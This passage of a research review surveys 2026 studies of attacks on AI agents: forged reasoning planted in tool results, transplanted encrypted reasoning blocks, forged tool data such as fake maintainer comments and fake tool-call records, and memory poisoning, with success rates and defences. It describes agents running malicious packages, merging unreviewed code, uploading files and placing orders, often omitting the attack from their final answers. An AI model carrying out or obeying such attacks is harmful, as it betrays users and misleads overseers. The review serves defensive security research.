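Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a real conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each answer. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. The probe therefore worked on conversations, though its training data contained none. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they placed the whole conversation inside a user label,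 as if the user had typed it all, the reasoning again scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

Because a single conversation is weak evidence, the researchers also tested four open models on 200 real conversations. They put the users' messages inside a tool label to imitate a command that an attacker has planted in a tool result. The messages still had user scores of 76–88%, and their tool scores never exceeded 20%.

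The scores also predicted which attacks would succeed. When Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by score, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. In the chat experiment, the forged reasoning had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning. After the rewriting, the forged reasoning scored 29%.

In a test on agents, one planted command stayed the same while the text around it varied in 212 ways. Some versions simply stated that what followed came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent tried to upload the file 2% of the time when the command's user score was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest. Only 24% of the 212 versions claimed to come from the user, but all of those in the top 5% by score did.

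This last result is a correlation, because a wrapping could also affect obedience in other ways, such as by making the command clearer. Ye and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the link held even among wrappings that claimed the same role. The probes are also linear classifiers, which detect only certain patterns. They show that style and labels leave similar traces in the activations, but the model may also store the true label in a form they miss. Because the probes need access to a model's activations, Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters.

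If they are right, training a model to be suspicious of forged reasoning would also make it suspicious of its own, because it cannot tell the two apart. It might then waste effort re-examining sound conclusions, and its written reasoning would be a poorer guide to what it does next.

### Do reasoning tags matter?

Ye and colleagues concluded that style overrides labels. But Illendula, Livingston and colleagues found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (November 2026) that tags can make a large difference. They asked agents running on two open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, to summarise a business document with an attack planted in it. The attack was meant to make the agent either open a remote connection that would let someone read secrets from its computer, or add a hidden weakness to a shared code project.

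The planted text came in three voices. One addressed the agent as a user would, presenting the task as a security exercise. The other two copied reasoning that MiniMax and GLM had produced when asked to carry out the same task. Each voice appeared with and without the tags that mark a model's reasoning. Two goals, two models, three voices and two tag conditions made 24 combinations, each run 50 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. People read every transcript and counted a success only if the agent achieved the whole goal.

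| Planted text | MiniMax, remote connection | MiniMax, code project | GLM, remote connection | GLM, code project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning, with tags | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax's reasoning, no tags | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning, with tags | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning, no tags | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| User's voice, with or without tags | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

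The version in the user's voice failed in all 400 runs, although it contained a request for the same actions. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' claim that the apparent speaker can matter more than the request. But the result covers only one wording, and in the earlier study, commands in a user's voice succeeded 70% of the time with the best wrappings.

On MiniMax, adding tags to text in the model's own style of reasoning made the attack succeed about five times as often. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with 50 runs per condition, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The increase suggests that style alone does not determine whether a model treats text as its own, since the tags should then have added little.

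The two studies disagree partly because they tested different labels. Ye and colleagues tested the real role label, which the agent's software adds and an attacker cannot change. The second study tested imitation tags inside a document that was still labeled as a tool result. The real label therefore failed to stop the attack in either study. An imitation tag is another cue the attacker controls, much like the plain statements that raised user scores in the first study.

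The two studies still differ on how well style works without tags. Untagged forgeries succeeded 56–70% of the time in the first study but at most 10% in the second. The second study had a stricter measure of success, requiring the agent to finish a task that could take several steps, while Ye and colleagues counted an attempt. The forgeries in the first study were also arguments that a forbidden action was allowed, whereas those in the second showed a model working through the task.

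The models themselves account for at least some of it. In a separate chat experiment, Illendula and colleagues gave three models the same 100 short forgeries, ten times each, to test whether they would reveal customer records they had been told to protect. Adding reasoning tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (11.8% without tags, 10.6% with them). Since the forgeries were identical, the contrast must come from the models or the software that runs them. Some models seem to have learned to associate reasoning with its tags more strongly than others. The tags had the largest effect on GLM-5.3-Flash even though its model family no longer uses them, and Illendula and colleagues have no explanation for this.

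Illendula and colleagues' results for each model's own voice are harder to interpret. MiniMax followed its own reasoning more often than GLM's, but the MiniMax text also contained a plan that MiniMax had produced. The researchers acknowledge that the plan may have helped as much as the style did. The rewriting test by Ye and colleagues separates style from content better, because it kept the argument and changed only the wording.

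Forged reasoning was also less visible to the user. Agents nearly always mentioned the user-voiced attack in their final answer, omitting it in at most 18% of runs in any condition. They usually didn't mention the forged-reasoning attack, whether or not they had carried it out. Illendula and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the tags, but the evidence is mixed. When GLM read MiniMax's reasoning in the remote-connection task, its final answer omitted the attack in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without them. When MiniMax read GLM's reasoning in the same task, it omitted the attack less often with tags (80%) than without them (91%).

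Illendula and colleagues call stripping tags from incoming text an unreliable defence because some attacks succeed without tags. But it would have prevented about four fifths of the successful attacks that used MiniMax's own reasoning against it, and it takes almost no extra work. They also propose, but did not test, a separate filter that looks for text in the deployed model's reasoning style before the model reads it. The filter would examine only text from outside, so it would not make the model less likely to rely on its own reasoning.

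### Do models notice edits to their own reasoning?

If a model could reliably recognise its own reasoning, it might notice when someone had tampered with it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Each model first reasoned about questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. The researchers then altered half of the reasoning traces, put each trace back in the place reserved for the model's reasoning, and asked the model whether anyone had modified it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

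The researchers made some drastic changes, such as deleting the second half of a trace or replacing the whole trace with one that another model had written for the same question. Even when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models usually detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often the difference was not statistically significant. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. They detected changes in other models' reasoning about as well as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for oddities in the text and had no special familiarity with their own work.

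In another test, the researchers told the models that a change had occurred and asked where it was. On a set of 200 questions from many subjects, the models located a deleted or reworded step in fewer than 10% of cases. They located an added sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which was unrelated to the questions, in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model. But when the researchers inserted a sentence that was on topic but did not follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy at detecting tampering fell below chance. An attacker's addition would presumably also be on topic.

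These results seem to conflict with the evidence that MiniMax followed its own reasoning more often than GLM's. But a model may respond differently to two texts without being able to report any difference, and the content of MiniMax's own plan may also have played a part. Napa and colleagues altered reasoning where it normally appears, not in a tool result, and did not try to hijack an agent. They could not test the leading closed models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders write the model's reasoning, and they thought those models would probably do better. So far there is little reason to rely on a model to notice tampering when asked.

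### What encrypted reasoning blocks protect

Companies that run closed models check reasoning with cryptography instead. OpenAI and Anthropic use encrypted blocks that the agent's software sends back with each request. OpenAI includes the encrypted text when a developer requests it, according to its programming reference page *Class ResponseReasoningItem*. Each Anthropic block has a signature field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and some blocks also have a readable summary. When a block comes back, Anthropic decrypts the reasoning and checks that a Claude model produced it. If the block has no summary, the servers ignore any text someone adds where the summary would go.

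The companies have not published the details of their encryption. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, infer from the blocks' structure that they use authenticated encryption, a standard method that both hides a message and reveals any change to it. In outline, the provider computes

(c, τ) = Enc_K(n, a, r)

Here r is the reasoning, K is the provider's secret key, n is a number that differs for each block, and a is information that the provider binds to the reasoning without encrypting it. The output is the encrypted text c and a short check value τ. If anyone changes c or a, τ no longer matches and the server rejects the block. Nobody without K can compute a valid τ for their own reasoning.

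*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026) describes tests of this protection on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Any change to the encrypted data produced an error, as intended, but unaltered blocks also worked in other conversations and in other customers' accounts. In one case, the model's answer in a new conversation included a number from the original one, so the model had evidently read the transplanted reasoning. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the finding, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

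A valid block of encrypted reasoning proves only that one of the provider's models wrote it, and an attacker can ask such a model to think about almost anything. Panfilov and colleagues put genuine blocks containing malicious instructions into new conversations, including the record of a long research task, which a person might share so that others can resume it without repeating the work. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script that did what the user asked but also sent the user's presentation to an attacker's server. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 uploaded a file of research notes each time the file changed. The models treated the planted blocks as their own earlier reasoning, and neither the user nor a program monitoring the visible text could read the instructions because the blocks were encrypted. The researchers did not measure how often these attacks succeed.

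The researchers told the companies about the attacks before publishing in August 2026, and the attacks then stopped working. In a later summary, Panfilov and colleagues describe the main remedy as binding each block to its conversation and to the model that produced it. In the formula above, a provider could make a short digest of the earlier conversation part of *a*, so that the block would fail the check in any other conversation.

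According to Anthropic, its check on the earlier conversation applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. This is partly to protect private data in reasoning traces when someone shares or leaks a transcript. Some Claude models can still read certain other models' blocks, so that customers can change models partway through a conversation.

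These checks verify where a block came from but not whether its reasoning is sound. If an agent reads a malicious email and draws a false conclusion from it, the resulting block is genuine and passes every check. Anthropic therefore advises developers who delete injected text from a conversation to delete every later reasoning block as well, because the model may have carried the attacker's idea into them.

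The checks also don't apply to forged reasoning in an email or a web page, because it arrives as part of a tool result and has no signature for the server to verify. The same is true of forged reasoning that an agent saves to its memory and later retrieves as ordinary text. Once the server has decrypted the genuine reasoning, both kinds are readable text in the same context, and the model can tell them apart only by their labels, style and content. In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning in a web page succeeded more than half the time against closed models, even though those models kept their full reasoning hidden from users.

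If the user would not expect Claude to trust a file, Anthropic tells developers to put it only in a tool result. This labels the file correctly, but it protects the user only to the extent that the label affects how the model treats the file.

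## How can false tool results mislead an agent that ignores injected commands?

An agent that refuses every command planted in its email must still rely on much of what its email tool returns, such as who sent each message. Agent data injection exploits this by forging a fact the agent relies on, so that the agent does what its user asked but with false information. Choi and colleagues introduced the attack in July 2026 and tested it on agents running GPT-5.2. With no added defences, forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for planted instructions.

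### Data that passes for the tool's own

Choi and colleagues write a call to the model as LLM(I, D), with the data D split into a trusted part, D_T, and an untrusted part, D_U. Let D_A be the attacker's text, and D_U ‖ D_A the untrusted data with that text embedded in it. The two attacks then differ only on the right-hand side:

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))
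- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The sign ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both cases. The attacker's text arrives in the untrusted data (left side), but the model responds as if the text were among the instructions or the facts that a tool supplied (right side).

Suppose a stranger emails the firm whose bookkeeper wants to pay a paper supplier. Part of the message body is formatted to look like a separate email in the tool's output, with the supplier's address in the sender field and an invoice that gives a different account number. The mail service records the stranger as the sender of the whole message, but the model may mistake it for two emails, one of them from the supplier. The message doesn't need to contain a command, because the bookkeeper has already asked the agent to pay. The firm's rule that someone must confirm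 new bank details by phone could still prevent the payment, if the agent applies it.

If a stranger only claims to write on the supplier's behalf, the agent can check the claim against the sender's address. The cover stories that fooled Gemini in Canale's tests were claims of this kind. Data injection is harder to catch because it forges the sender's address too.

Choi and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, named the forged sender of a message if asked who had sent it. In a similar test on the workplace chat service Slack, Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's text to the channel's administrator.

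Developers often define prompt injection in a way that excludes false tool results. Anthropic describes prompt injections as adversarial instructions hidden in content. It presented Claude Opus 4.5 as a new standard in resisting them, but said the problem was far from solved. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against prompt injection, counts an attack as successful only if the model completes the task in the injected instruction. It also assumes that someone has already told the agent which inputs to trust, and it puts the untrusted ones in a message with its own role. But an email result contains both trusted and untrusted data. If the whole result goes into the untrusted message, the agent still has to rely on the sender field inside it.

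### Why escaping fails

Tools organise their results with delimiters, which are punctuation marks or tags that show where one item ends and the next begins. Delimiters separate the fields of an email, one email from another, and one tool call from the next. Attackers have long inserted delimiters into text that other software processes. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker fills in a web form with characters that make a database treat the rest of the entry as a command.

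The usual remedy for such attacks is escaping. Before passing on untrusted text, the software alters any delimiters in it so that the receiving program treats them as ordinary characters. This works because the receiving program's parser splits text into parts by fixed rules and recognises only exact delimiters.

A language model infers the structure of data from how the text looks, and an escaped delimiter looks much like a real one. Choi and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "probabilistic delimiter injection". They tested it on GPT-5.2 with data in JSON, a format in which each value has a named field. Escaped delimiters misled the model in 41.8% of attempts. Four other approximations of delimiters, including characters that aren't delimiters in JSON, succeeded 35.8–43.3% of the time. A parser would have read all five as plain text.

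Copying the delimiters exactly mattered more in the format that browser agents use for web pages. Those agents' tools do not escape anything, so an attacker can copy the real delimiters. Exact copies misled GPT-5.2 every time, while approximations succeeded in 20–53.3% of attempts.

The fake record also worked better when it was complete. Across six models, a complete imitation of a JSON record succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, while loose fields that did not form a valid record succeeded 11.8–20% of the time. The models seem to respond to the overall shape of a record more than to any single character. This may help explain why imitating a log's structure worked so well on summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

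### Three attacks on real products

Choi and colleagues attacked six products in three ways. They report that the attacks worked, but not how often. In each case, the attacker was an ordinary user of a website who had no access to the agent or the victim's account, but who did need to know how the agent lays out its data. Anyone who runs the agent can see some of these layouts, but the researchers had to get the model to reveal others, which does not always work.

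The first attack forged the identifier of an element on a web page. A browser agent normally sends the model content extracted from a page rather than the page's full code. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how that product inserts scripts into a page to extract its content and carry out clicks. The model, on Anthropic's servers, receives the content and returns instructions. The page-reading tools that Choi and colleagues studied produce a summary in which each button, link or passage has an identifier. The agent's software keeps a private list that matches these identifiers to the real elements. To click something, the model returns its identifier and the software looks up the matching element.

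The attacker posted a product review that imitated a page-summary entry for a harmless button, but with the identifier of the button that buys the product. The user asked only for a summary of the reviews. The model tried to click the harmless button to see more of a review, and the software clicked the purchase button instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, the open-source Nanobrowser, and Google's Antigravity, a coding agent that can also browse. All three numbered page elements in order, so the attacker could predict the right identifier. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack on Claude in Chrome placed a one-click order for a product the user had not asked for.

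The second attack forged a comment by a software project's maintainer. Programmers often look for bug fixes in public discussions on GitHub, where anyone can post. A careful user might therefore tell a coding agent to apply only a fix suggested by the project's maintainer. The tool that retrieves comments returns each author's name and role, and the agents generally refused to run commands from anyone else. The attacker posted a comment containing text that looked like a second comment, in which a maintainer recommended a command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated it as the maintainer's advice and ran the command on the user's computer. In the Claude Code example, the command installed a malicious package.

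The user had told the agent to trust only the maintainer. The agent followed this instruction but was wrong about who the maintainer was, so the precaution made no difference.

The third attack forged a record of an earlier tool call. When a coding agent reviews a proposed change to a project, it normally reads the description and then fetches the code. The attacker wrote a description that imitated a completed call to fetch the code, along with a harmless result. The same three coding agents mistook this for a call they had already made, judged the change safe and merged it without looking at the real code. In the Claude Code example, the real change added a malicious script to the project's login page.

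This attack could do the most damage, because an attacker who can forge a tool call can forge any fact a tool might return. It resembles the forged reasoning that Illendula and colleagues studied. In both cases, the agent's software correctly labels the planted text as part of a tool result, but the model treats it as part of the agent's own history.

### What the confirmation prompts left out

Most of these products ask the user for approval at some point, but the approval requests did not contain what a user would need to spot the attack. The coding agents asked before running any command, but they explained the command in the words of a model that had already accepted the forged data. For the malicious package, Claude Code told the user that the maintainer had suggested it. For the merge, it gave only the number of the proposed change. A developer could have read the code separately, but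 that would have meant doing the review the agent was supposed to do.

Accounts of Claude in Chrome differ. According to Choi and colleagues, it asked for confirmation before clicking but did not specify which element it would click or why. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese security firm FPT IS, describes a later test in which the user approved a plan at the start and the agent then clicked without asking again. The product or its settings may have changed between the tests. The later design gives the user even less chance to notice the attack, because the model writes the plan before it reads the page. The attacker's text could not yet affect the plan, which listed only harmless steps.

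In that test, the model placed the order before it identified the deceptive review as an attack. It then refused to click the button on the order confirmation, but the button only closed the message, so refusing did not cancel the purchase.

Choi and colleagues did not measure how often users would approve these requests, and some users might become suspicious. The agent's software could make the approval prompts more useful by filling them in from its own records, though none of the tests included such a prompt. The list that matches identifiers to elements was never corrupted, so a prompt could have shown the real label of the purchase button. The software could also show the author's name as GitHub supplied it.

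### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues measured how easily forged data misleads models by testing the models outside an agent. They built 157 test cases, 112 with JSON data and 45 with web pages. Most of the JSON came from real Google and GitHub services, with personal details removed, and included emails, calendar entries, file lists, and bug reports with their comments. The researchers made up the rest of the JSON, which consisted of reviews of academic papers. They also made up the web pages, which followed Nanobrowser's format.

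In each case, the model had to answer a simple question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. The attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data. These rates therefore measure misreading, which might do no harm in a real agent. None of the cases involved a forged tool call, so the tests don't measure how often the kind of forgery used in the merge attack succeeds.

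The table shows how often the attacks succeeded without a defence and with each of the two remedies. The figures for random tags and identifiers assume that the attacker did not try to guess them.

| Model | JSON, no defence | JSON, random tags | JSON, characters stripped | Web, no defence | Web, random identifiers | Web, characters stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 0% | 8.3% |
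| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 60.0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 0% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0% | 3.0% | 93.3% | 0% | 18.3% |

All six models date from 2025. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time on JSON and 33.3–100% on web pages. Without any attack, the models answered 81.2–84.8% of the JSON questions and 97.8–100% of the web questions correctly, so they could usually read both formats.

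Choosing a different model can apparently lower the risk, but even the most resistant of the six failed about a third of the time. FPT IS concludes that a more capable model offers no protection, because it reads a page's structure in the same way. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5.2 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, but Gemini 3 Pro was misled on web pages about a third as often as Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 also did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on web pages, although that difference could be due to chance. Without a defence, the attack success rates on web pages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were only about 15 separate attacks.

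### Random identifiers and stripped characters

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, resisted the click attack because it gives page elements random identifiers each time it runs. Someone who posts a review beforehand cannot know which identifier the purchase button will have. Choi and colleagues applied this idea to both formats. On web pages, they replaced the numbers with random identifiers. In JSON, they added a random six-character tag to every field name and told the model to trust only fields with the correct tag.

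These changes lowered the success rate to 0% on web pages and to at most 3% on JSON. They did not affect ordinary accuracy on web pages. On JSON, accuracy barely changed for the OpenAI and Google models, but it fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also tested attacks in which the attacker guessed the identifier correctly. On web pages the protection disappeared, and attacks succeeded 60–100% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded 73.3% of the time, more than twice the 33.3% rate with no defence. A correct guess is very unlikely, because a six-character identifier made of lower-case letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values (36⁶).

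Guessing the tag correctly made almost no difference on JSON, where the attack success rate stayed at or below 3%. This is surprising if the defence depends on the attacker not knowing the tag. The added instruction about which fields to trust may have made the models read the structure more carefully, or the tags may have made the real fields easier to recognise. Choi and colleagues did not test the instruction and the tags separately, so it isn't clear which kept the success rate low.

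Random tags need a format with named fields or numbered elements, so they cannot protect plain text, and coding agents can receive GitHub comments as plain text. The tags also do little when the agent processes a list as a whole. In tests on complete agents, a fake transaction could still distort the total of an account's transactions because the agent included it despite its wrong tag.

The other remedy removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields before the model reads them. It has to remove a wide range of characters because so many can pass for delimiters. This lowered the attack's success rate to 0–3% on JSON and 0–26.7% on web pages, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained the most vulnerable.

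Stripping characters reduced accuracy much more than random tags did. The share of correct answers without an attack fell to 67.9–72.3% on JSON and 67.2–80.6% on web pages, because stripping also damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text. Random tags blocked more attacks on web pages without reducing accuracy, so stripping makes little sense there. It might still suit a field that never needs punctuation, though the tests did not examine fields separately.

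### How the companies responded

The researchers told the companies about the attacks in January 2026, according to FPT IS. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser's developers had not replied by the time the paper appeared. FPT IS found no reports of criminals using the method.

In July 2026, the researchers repeated the click attack on Claude in Chrome with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and it still worked. According to FPT IS, Choi told the news site The Hacker News that month that no company had informed the team of a released or planned fix. A company could have changed its product without telling them. The July test did not include the coding agents, and it predates Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so it does not show whether the attack works on those models.

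## What happens when an attacker writes to an agent's memory or working files?

A misleading email normally affects only the task in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the false information, it can also affect later tasks, long after the email has left the context. A false account number in the memory of the bookkeeper's agent could divert every future payment meant for the paper supplier. By then the agent would be reading the number from its own records rather than from a stranger's email.

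Researchers call this memory poisoning. The attack takes effect only after a delay, which gives it more chances to fail. The agent has to write the false entry, retrieve it in a later session and then act on it. The headline result in several studies is a write rate close to 100%, but that covers only the first stage.

### Written, retrieved, acted on

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage separately. They give each stage an indicator that equals 1 if the stage succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the attack succeeds only if all three equal 1:

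I(attack) = I(written) × I(retrieved) × I(used)

Over many cases, an attack's success rate is the share of attempts that write an entry, times the share of written entries that the software retrieves, times the share of retrieved entries that the model uses.

The attacker in the study controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, and has no access to the memory or to later conversations. The researchers had a language model write and revise a reusable passage that gets an assistant to save a false memory about its user. They tested it on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500 of these, the false memory was meant to change the assistant's answers, for example through an invented preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change an agent's actions, for example through a false record that the user always wants files uploaded to a certain address.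 The later request was either related or unrelated to the false memory, and a separate, smaller model chose which stored memories to put in the context.

GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of the 500 cases about answers. In the 100 cases with an unrelated later request, it saved all 100 false memories, but the software retrieved only 5 and none of them affected the answer. When the later request was related, the software retrieved 95 of 100, and 58 affected the answer.

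The table gives the results for false memories about actions. The first four columns of figures are for related requests.

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | All three stages | All three, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% | 5% |
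| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |

The write rate overstates the danger somewhat when the later request fits the false memory, and greatly when it doesn't. But an attacker can choose a false memory that fits a request most users make, such as sending a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted almost all attacks at the first stage, so its two rates of 100% come from only three entries.

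An attack's success rate on one later request can also understate the danger, because the entry stays in the store. When the later request was unrelated, GPT-5.5 acted on 2 of the 85 action memories it had written (about 2.4%). If each new request carried the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of 30 would trigger the attack would be about one half. Real requests are not independent, and some false memories may never fit anything the user asks.

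The attack's success also depends on how memories are retrieved. Some products, including ChatGPT, put every stored memory in the context. With this method, four of the five models acted on the false memory in 7–11% of unrelated agent tasks, and Sonnet never did. A search by meaning retrieved the false memory for nearly every unrelated agent task. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate success rates of up to 27.5% for such a search, but this is probably too high. They did not measure how often models acted on memories the search had retrieved, and instead used the rate for the few memories that the selecting model had judged relevant. The 27.5% estimate is for Gemini, which acted on the false memory in only 7% of unrelated tasks when every memory was in its context.

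Some systems have a second model write memories. In this study, that model saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the attacker had to get the false claim into the reply first. With this setup, GPT-5.5's write rate fell from 99.8% to 75% for memories about answers, and from 91.5% to 46.5% for memories about actions. In a smaller test across all the assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second model saved the false memory 24.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

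Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) got similar results with email and calendar invitations in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They tested five memory systems on four smaller models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, a message claims that a colleague's email address has changed, and the agent later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker. The agents stored about 98% of the false entries and acted on about 60%. The researchers paired each attack with a later, related request, so the 60% corresponds to the related requests in the table.

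### Four ways into the memory

An agent can save false information without anyone telling it to save anything. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels by what sets off the write and what decides its content:

1. Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
2. The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
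3. The conversation reaches a length limit or ends, and the agent condenses it into a summary that it keeps.
4. The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They sort attacks into six classes. Two use the first channel, where the attacker plants either an explicit command to save something or a conditional command that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion. Another uses the third channel, where the attacker repeats a claim so that the model writing the summary will rate it as important. Two more exploit a vague saving policy, by planting either a plausible false fact or an invented record of a past success that the agent is likely to copy. In the last class, the attacker slips a harmful step into a task that the agent then saves as a skill.

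Dash and colleagues ran their benchmark of 3,240 attacks, MPBench, on OpenClaw and HERMES, two self-hosted agents that both used the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the agent wrote the false entry and how often a written entry affected its response to a related request in a later session. Multiplying these two rates gives the success rate for the whole attack.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used, if written | Whole attack | HERMES: written | Used, if written | Whole attack |
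|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |
| Invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36% |

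OpenClaw has no fourth channel, so the last attack does not apply to it. Over the whole attack, conditional and explicit commands are about equally dangerous to OpenClaw, although the write rate for conditional commands is almost four times as high.

Both agents used the same model, so the large gap between them must come from their software. HERMES saves to memory more readily and places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it remember useful things but also helps an attacker. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it.

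The researchers used only one model, so the figures may also not hold for others. For email, web pages and workplace chat, they put the malicious text next to the user's request, with a label, rather than having the agent fetch it with a tool. They also told the agent to treat the text as untrusted, a warning that a real agent might not get.

Detectors built for prompt injection missed many of the attacks. The best of the four tested, which uses a large language model to inspect the text, caught 84% of attacks that relied on commands or repetition but only 43% of the others. A false statement about a company's network policy, for example, has the same form as a true one. The attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) spreads its effect over several experiences, each harmless by itself, so a filter that examines entries one at a time would have little to detect.

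### Genuine entries already in the store

MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an ordinary user poison an agent's shared memory just by asking the agent questions. The questions contain a plausible claim, such as that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. The agent stores how it handled the question as an example, then follows that example when another user asks about the patient. On most of their datasets, Dong and colleagues reported success rates above 95% for writing to the memory and above 70% for the full attack.

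*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) re-examines the attack on an agent that looks up medical records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

The agent retrieved the three stored questions that differed from the new one by the fewest characters. The planted questions mentioned a second patient, so genuine questions about the first patient were often closer matches. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the planted questions were retrieved again, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Planting four questions instead of two made little difference.

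The researchers conclude that the attack would be much harder on a hospital system with millions of records, but their evidence is limited because they tested all 50 wordings of the attack on the same pair of patients. The size of the store may also matter less than what it contains, as Chang and colleagues found for document search. For example, a hospital might have millions of records but few stored questions about a particular patient.

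Other attacks have worked on stores with plenty of genuine entries. Torres and colleagues first filled each agent's memory with a simulated week of work. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added three false entries to a store of 300 genuine ones and got agents to choose a riskier tool in up to 85.9% of cases. Both groups wrote their entries to match the requests they expected. A false claim that a colleague has a new address may also have no genuine entry to compete with, or may look like an update to an old one. Pulipaka and colleagues found that existing memories had little effect on whether most models saved a false one, so any protection from genuine entries has to come at the later stages.

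### Screening what the agent saves

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to follow instructions in documents to save memories. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a plain version of this defence barely helped GPT-5.5, which still wrote 94.6% of the false memories about answers. A version that a program had refined against attacks cut the rate to 1.2%. Attackers who could see the refined version and adapt to it raised the rate to 15.2%, and on Kimi K2.6 they raised it from 6.2% to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote none of the false memories under the refined version, even against adaptive attacks.

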